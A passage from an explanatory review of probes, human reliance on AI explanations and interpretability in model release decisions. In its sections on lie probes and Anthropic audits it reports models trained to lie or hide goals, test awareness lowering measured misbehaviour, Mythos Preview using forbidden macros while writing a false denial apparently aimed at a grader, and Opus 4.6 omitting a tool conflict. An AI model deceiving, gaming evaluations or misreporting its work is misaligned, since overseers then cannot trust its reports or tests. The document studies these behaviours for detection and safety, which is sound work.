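where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all five answers name warfarin, H is 0. If two name warfarin, two name apixaban and one names no blood thinner, H is about 1.05, and the doctor should check the record.

In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.71 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.87 for the simple probe. Semantic entropy also takes more computation, because the model has to write several answers, while the probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway. The probe's advantage is less certain on short answers. On trivia questions put to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a basic measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the simple probe.

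*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, and its results are less encouraging for every method. It tested 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets, mostly with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best methods usually used the model's internals, but using them did not guarantee a good result. For the smallest model, methods that used activations averaged an AUC of 0.659, while those that used only the text averaged 0.661.

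No method did well on summarisation, which is the task the hospital needs. The best AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.70 across the four models, and for one of them the best method was a version of SelfCheckGPT. One simple probe scored 0.93 at spotting mistakes in a model's use of software tools but only 0.67 on the same model's summaries, even though Li and colleagues had set aside training examples from each dataset. The hospital therefore cannot judge a probe by its results on another task.

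A probe can also check text from a model whose supplier keeps the activations secret. When Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on answers written by other models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. The hospital could therefore run each summary through an open model and probe that model's activations, though this would take extra compute. The result suggests that the probes mostly detect general signs of a doubtful claim rather than knowledge specific to the model that wrote it.

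### Errors that come from a familiar association

A language model may guess the birthplace of a person it has never encountered in training. It may also wrongly give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes detect such guesses much better than mistaken associations.

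To separate these errors, the researchers blocked information from flowing from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as an association. In Llama 3 8B, such errors involved much the same internal steps as correct recall. The best probe had an AUC of 0.93 for guesses and 0.69 for associations. The probability the model gave its answer also detected guesses well (0.86), but it was no better than chance for associations (0.49). Methods that check for agreement between answers also detected associations poorly.

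The warfarin error is probably of this kind, so the model might well write "warfarin" in all five summaries. Associations were also more common where the model knew more, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues used short factual completions and two fairly small models, so these figures may not apply to summaries of patient records.

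Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that a probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead detect whether the model would endorse them. The two usually go together, so Lu looked for cases where they did not, such as a model that gives 197 as the answer to 14 × 14 and then judges this to be correct. A probe for correctness should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. But when Lu trained probes on maths and tested them on questions about films, or the reverse, they ranked the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of such pairs across four models.

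Lu selected cases in which the model confidently misjudged its own answer, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. A probe that tracks the model's judgment is still useful if that judgment is usually right. But it will tend to miss wrong answers that the model would rate as correct, and the doctor has no other warning of those.

### Probes for lies

A probe that tracks what the model represents as true should be better suited to catching lies, which are statements the model represents as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for strategic deception, using a method that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model processes a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.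 The researchers train the probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it received. They leave out the activations for the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

Despite this simple training, the probe worked well on more realistic deception, with AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. A doctor or an auditor has to act on the probe's flags, so an error in the threshold matters to them even if the probe ranks answers well.

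Probes of this type often fail on new kinds of lies. Natarajan and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 9B that had an AUC of 0.98 on lies the model told to convince a user of something. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, its AUC was 0.37, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.70, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results.

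Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies by open models, provides a wider test. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses four datasets from the collection with Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. It compares an ordinary probe, trained on other data, with one trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| What the model lies about | AUC of ordinary probe | AUC of probe trained on the same kind of lie |
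|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations evidently contained useful information about each kind of lie, but the ordinary probe was often tuned to the wrong pattern. The comparison is not quite fair, because the specially trained probe was applied to the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabelled examples in the datasets on hazardous subjects. They warn that a model trained to say something false may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the statement or may be repeating a learned response.

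Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed what they believed. One model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell, but 0.52 on these trained-in lies. A new probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

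Four months later, that conclusion looked too pessimistic for some of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more complex probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They tested the probes on seven types of model from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own, each trained to deny a hidden goal. The probes had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight types. The same denial can be true for one model and false for another, so nobody could get these results from the text alone.

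However, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well. Comparing the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie gave a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. This method requires access to the model's probabilities but not its activations. On other tasks, asking is much less accurate than probing. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that probes correctly classified code as secure or insecure 72–77% of the time, while the same models' yes-or-no answers were right 49–52% of the time.

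A good probe can still mislead an auditor. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free tier. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would not have discovered the steering. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" the denial when it is playing the free-tier role.

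### Probes in production

Developers already use probes on live traffic, though not to tell users which answers to believe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of such probes in its public Gemini models. The paper's most accurate design allows requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. In a separate result, a combination of the same kind outperformed the language model at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

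The probes had the most difficulty with text unlike their training examples. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, partly because a few harmful lines had little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. A design that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average did better. A hospital would face the same problem if it trained a probe on short records and then used it on a patient with decades of notes.

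Other obstacles are more practical. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that runs probes while a server handles many users' requests at once, and that can stop a reply partway through. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that small numerical differences between server set-ups do not harm probes that read the same prompt, so a hospital could probably test a probe on one set of machines and use it on another.

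### Relying on a probe that nobody understands

Probes complicate the dispute over whether trust should come from a model's behaviour or from looking inside it. The hospital's probe uses the model's activations, but the doctor has reason to rely on it because pharmacists have counted how many errors it catches and misses. Nobody has to know what the weights in w represent if the probe has a good record on the kinds of statement the doctor wants to rely on and the version of the model she is using.

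The pattern a probe reads may not help produce the model's answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that distinguished true from false statements across many subjects. Steering the model along that direction made its answers slightly worse. Such steering would not help an engineer repair the model, but a doctor could still use the direction to decide which of the model's statements to check.

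Gao's case for understanding safety methods applies to probes too, because people who know why a probe works may be able to predict when it will fail. Ying and colleagues offer some support for this. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, worked well on others, but had AUCs of only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with the user. The researchers could account for almost all of this variation by comparing the directions that different probes had learned:

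similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A is the direction of the probe in question, and w_B is the direction of a probe trained on the new kind of statement. Σ describes how activations vary in the new data, so directions in which they hardly vary count for little. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a simpler measure that ignored Σ explained 56%.

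It is of limited use as a forecast, though, because the hospital would need labelled examples of the new kind of statement to find w_B, and it could use those examples to test the old probe directly.

The work by Cheang and colleagues is a better example of what understanding can add. If probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, they should be weakest where a false statement matches a common association. The hospital can use this before its probe has missed an error. Because blood thinners are commonly prescribed for atrial fibrillation, it could ask someone to check every blood thinner in the summary of a patient with that condition, whether or not the probe has flagged it.

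## What explanations do to people's reliance

A probe's flag or a list of drugs to double-check helps only if the doctor responds to it sensibly. The same is true of explanations, which developers often offer in the hope that users will trust a model more. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, suggest that suitable explanations might foster trust. But the doctor needs to believe the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, not trust it more in general. Researchers have tested several thousand people to see whether explanations make their trust selective in this way.

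### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer questions with advice from a model that is sometimes wrong. Researchers count how often people accept wrong advice, called overreliance, and how often they reject right advice, called underreliance. An experiment needs both right and wrong advice to measure both.

On yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of the person and the model together is

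a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and o is the share of wrong answers that she accepts.

This total can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 statements in the hospital's summaries are true, and the doctor accepts 80% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Her accuracy is 77%. After the hospital adds explanations, she accepts 95% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones. Her accuracy rises to 87.5%, but she catches two of the ten errors instead of five. If she accepted every statement, her accuracy would be 90% and she would catch no errors.

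Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people working with a model did worse than the model alone in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In one study, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model that explained its answers. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better to accept all its answers. Bansal and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either does alone.

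### Seeing how a simple model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of facts about the apartment, with weights such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw these weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two facts about each apartment for some people and eight for others. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

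In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. They were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

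The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weights showed where the extra money came from. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they met the model, and those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

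weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the more complex hidden one.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This made people better at correcting the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Among people who weren't told, those who saw the weights once again did worse than those who didn't.

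The participants were members of the public using a very simple model, so doctors might respond differently. But the experiment is a demanding test of whether understanding a model improves people's reliance on it, because the weights were a complete and accurate account of how the model worked. The researchers used the weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, but showing participants the weights made them worse at noticing those errors.

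### Explanations that raise acceptance

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer on the logic test.

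On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its preferred answer. On the other tasks too, working with the model beat working alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. Replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by an expert did not help significantly either.

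The totals combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This fits Shen's worry that people rely too much on models that look understandable. But on book reviews, the highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think most people may have already been able to see the right answer in those cases, and learned from the model's obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

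They also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less with its doubtful answers, as the researchers had hoped, but knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone the right one, and people did not become significantly more accurate overall.

### Data scientists looking for faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested the expectation that engineers would use explanations better than the public. They watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools that chart how each fact about a person affects a model's prediction. The model used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model unusually likely to predict a high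 income at that age.

The data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Only four noticed the problem with age. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average.

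Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important facts look like the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the charts, but they rated the model as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale.

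The study shows that giving engineers an interpretability tool does not necessarily enable them to debug. The hospital's engineers could look at a chart linking atrial fibrillation to warfarin and decide that it makes medical sense. The study does not show that the tools made debugging worse, because neither part included people working without one.

### Explanations from language models

When a language model explains an answer, it usually writes a justification, which may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Users often miss this distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took at least some of its responses as accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

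Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with advice from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

The last column of the table estimates what would happen if Theta were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

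| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy in the experiment | Estimated accuracy with a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what the hospital wants. But with the better model, people would score higher with explanations than with sources alone, because accepting more answers raises accuracy when most of them are right. A hospital that judged the display only by overall accuracy might therefore choose explanations, even though they made doctors miss more errors.

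Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from a language model. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may come from differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

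### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out steps before answering, and users may see these steps or a summary of them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested their effect on high school graduates judging answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers.

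| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures for the full reasoning do not support this. Seeing the full reasoning helped people recognise right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a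 difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance.

The participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though another model had written the argument after the answer was given. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, but their judgments were right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

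*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. Fifty people read reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, with a single mistake inserted into some of the examples. They preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding the mistake in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms about correct reasoning, and sometimes to high trust with little willingness to check.

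*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

### When checking is cheap

The most convincing account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking takes effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, they may reasonably skip it. A simple version of the argument is that people check when

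q × B > c

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, B is what they gain by catching the error, and c is the cost of checking.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the right one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

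In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, where finding the exit without help was hard, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Other people received the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", and overrelied as much as those who got no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, but the list took much longer to check.

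In the easiest version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though a larger group would probably have missed a few. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the argument implies for a larger B.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose 2% of statements are false and the doctor values catching an error as much as an hour of her time. Checking a statement is then worth 72 seconds to her on average, so she will spend 15 seconds following a link to the original note but not five minutes searching the record. If a probe flags the statement and 27% of flagged statements are false, checking it is worth about 16 minutes, and she will search the record even without a link.

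This also explains some of the other results. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A reader could check the contradictory explanations with simple arithmetic, although only three questions had them and the researchers did not insert the contradictions.

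By contrast, a fluent explanation that the patient takes warfarin to prevent a stroke gives the doctor nothing to check except its plausibility, because it would read just as well if he didn't take warfarin. A link to his list of medicines would let her check whether he does. But links have a serious limitation. They can help her check what the summary contains, but they wouldn't reveal an allergy that it left out.

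Designers have begun to make models' reasoning easier to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that popular products often hide the reasoning steps, and that ordinary users have no established way to inspect them. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides reasoning into self-contained steps, so that a user can check and correct one without keeping the whole solution in mind. Users found this format more useful and easier to use. Given the results of Lim and colleagues, this finding is a reason to test whether users also catch more mistakes, but it doesn't show that they do.

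### Showing users features and circuits

None of these experiments showed people findings about a language model's internals, such as features or circuits. The closest comparison is the apartment study, in which people saw the true weights of a much simpler model and became worse at correcting large mistakes. A circuit diagram would be harder to read than two weights and probably less complete.

An internal finding should help the doctor if it helps her check what the model wrote. She learns little from a screen showing that features for "atrial fibrillation" and "blood thinner" were active when the model wrote "warfarin", because they would probably be active whether or not the patient takes the drug. If the screen instead shows that the model did not draw on the medicine list for that entry, she knows to check the list. As with a probe's flags, she could rely on this second message only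 if tests had shown that such messages were usually accurate.

The hospital could test both messages before relying on either. It could split doctors into groups that receive plain summaries, summaries with one of the messages, or summaries with links to the record. If every set contained known errors, the hospital could count how many each group caught, how many true statements they rejected, and how long they took.

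## How developers use interpretability when deciding on release

Before an AI company releases a model, it must decide, like the doctor but on a larger scale, whether it has good grounds to rely on the model in situations nobody has checked. Unlike the doctor, its staff can examine every activation. Anthropic's documents are the best source on how much this access helps, because they describe internal analyses of particular models and explain what the company concluded about the risk.

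### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developers did not intend. In one set of tests, the measured rate fell to 0%. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, so researchers subtracted directions in its activations that represent being in a test, and reran the tests. The rate rose to roughly 8%, according to the system card, which describes the model and its test results.

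If recognising the tests had made no difference, suppressing that recognition should have left the score at 0%. The score rose, which suggests that the test was faulty. Anthropic wanted to know how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the test partly measured how it behaves when it notices a test. The researchers were debugging, though the clearest fault was in the test, which they could make more realistic.

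The diagnosis lowered trust in the 0% score without providing a more reliable estimate. The pharmacists had set their 0.1% limit on the assumption that the model behaves in use as it does in the test, and 8% is 80 times that limit. Anthropic could not simply replace 0% with 8%, because subtracting a direction can disturb the model's other behavior and no customer uses the model in that altered state. The real rate could be lower than 8%, or higher if the steering suppressed only part of the model's awareness.

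### Turning activations into text and back

Researchers use steering to test suspicions they already have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that can suggest new suspicions. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a short passage of ordinary text instead of a list of dictionary entries.

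The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation, h, in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser more when the squared distance between h and ĥ is smaller, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

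Copies that go straight into this training write nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries of short texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They score the match as

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so at least a fifth of the variation is still missing.

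Suppose the hospital's engineers take the activation just before their model writes "warfarin". The verbaliser might write that the text is a patient summary, the patient has an irregular heartbeat and a blood thinner should come next. If the reconstructor can closely reproduce the original activation from this description, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

A close match doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code in which a remark about the weather stands for atrial fibrillation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the match only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

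Single statements in a description are much less reliable. The verbaliser makes false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", and further training did not reduce that rate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring words rather than appearing once. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

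The researchers could check these claims because they had the text. They have no such record of what a model believes or intends, so a statement like "the model suspects a test" needs other evidence. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. As with a probe, the information it reports can also be present in the activations without affecting the output.

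The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they capture something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match the edit about half the time.

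The method also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 1,000-token summary would take about half a million tokens. A developer can do this for a few puzzling cases, but a hospital could hardly do it for every patient.

### Faults in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used these autoencoders while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the user mentioned vodka, which had looked like the trigger. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

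The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples.

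This is stronger evidence that interpretability helps with debugging than a planted fault would provide, because the fault arose by accident, nobody knew its cause, and the explanation helped locate faulty data that engineers could correct. The hospital's engineers would like to do the same with warfarin.

In another case, internal evidence mainly changed how Anthropic described a fault. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deliberate dishonesty about the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared only as it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

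They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features influence a particular output. The graphs confirmed that the model's early answer had more influence than the tool's result. They are good evidence about where 491 came from, but weaker evidence about whether the model planned to deceive, because they estimate influence rather than intention.

There was less corroboration for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026. During a training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output did not mention a grader, but the descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead one.

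To study this kind of behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler case in Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's standing instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and the model usually chose an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it chose odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not recur through Anthropic's public service. The experiment makes the explanation of the macro case more plausible, but it used a different model and task.

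### Measuring test awareness in Opus 4.6

Researchers also used the autoencoders to look for the problem they had seen in Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any token indicated that the model recognised a test. For comparison, this method flagged 2 of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

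A response counts as test-aware if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions, which makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 4.9% of responses would count as test-aware by chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some of the changes were small enough to be noise.

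The researchers use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested. The measure can also miss obvious awareness. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder found less awareness than the model had expressed in its own writing. A developer could use a high reading to decide which test to repair, but a low reading would be a poor reason to trust the test's score.

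### A planted fault with a documented cause

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model with the planted fault from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems that score AI answers share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. An AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

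Investigators using the new autoencoders could find the cause without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found descriptions of it as a known bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any conditions. They had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

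The autoencoder did not always help. When the investigator could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not help investigators find significantly more of the individual biases.

Success depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Autoencoders trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed particular biases but not their common cause. Someone auditing an unknown fault would have no such hint. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was justified because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours the researchers' own method.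 Like the original game, these investigations concerned a single fault, so they cannot establish a general catch rate.

### The risk assessment of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in which the company had to reach a verdict on Mythos Preview, is the best test of what internal evidence adds to trust. The company judged the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This verdict covers actions such as secretly undermining safety research, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people, so an invented prescription for warfarin would fall outside this trust contract.

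Anthropic argues that the model probably would not attempt such actions, and that monitoring and security would probably catch or stop most attempts. Evidence from the model's internals appears mainly in the first part of this argument, where it plays a small role. In discussing why earlier models seemed safe, Anthropic mentions that a "limited amount" of internal investigation offers further reassurance.

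More specific evidence comes from a version of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment in which researchers used steering to suppress Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while the effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. This is mildly reassuring because those three are closer to the harms the assessment covers. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the steering would reliably expose a model that behaves badly only when it thinks a situation is real, and it did not use the steering in its most realistic audits.

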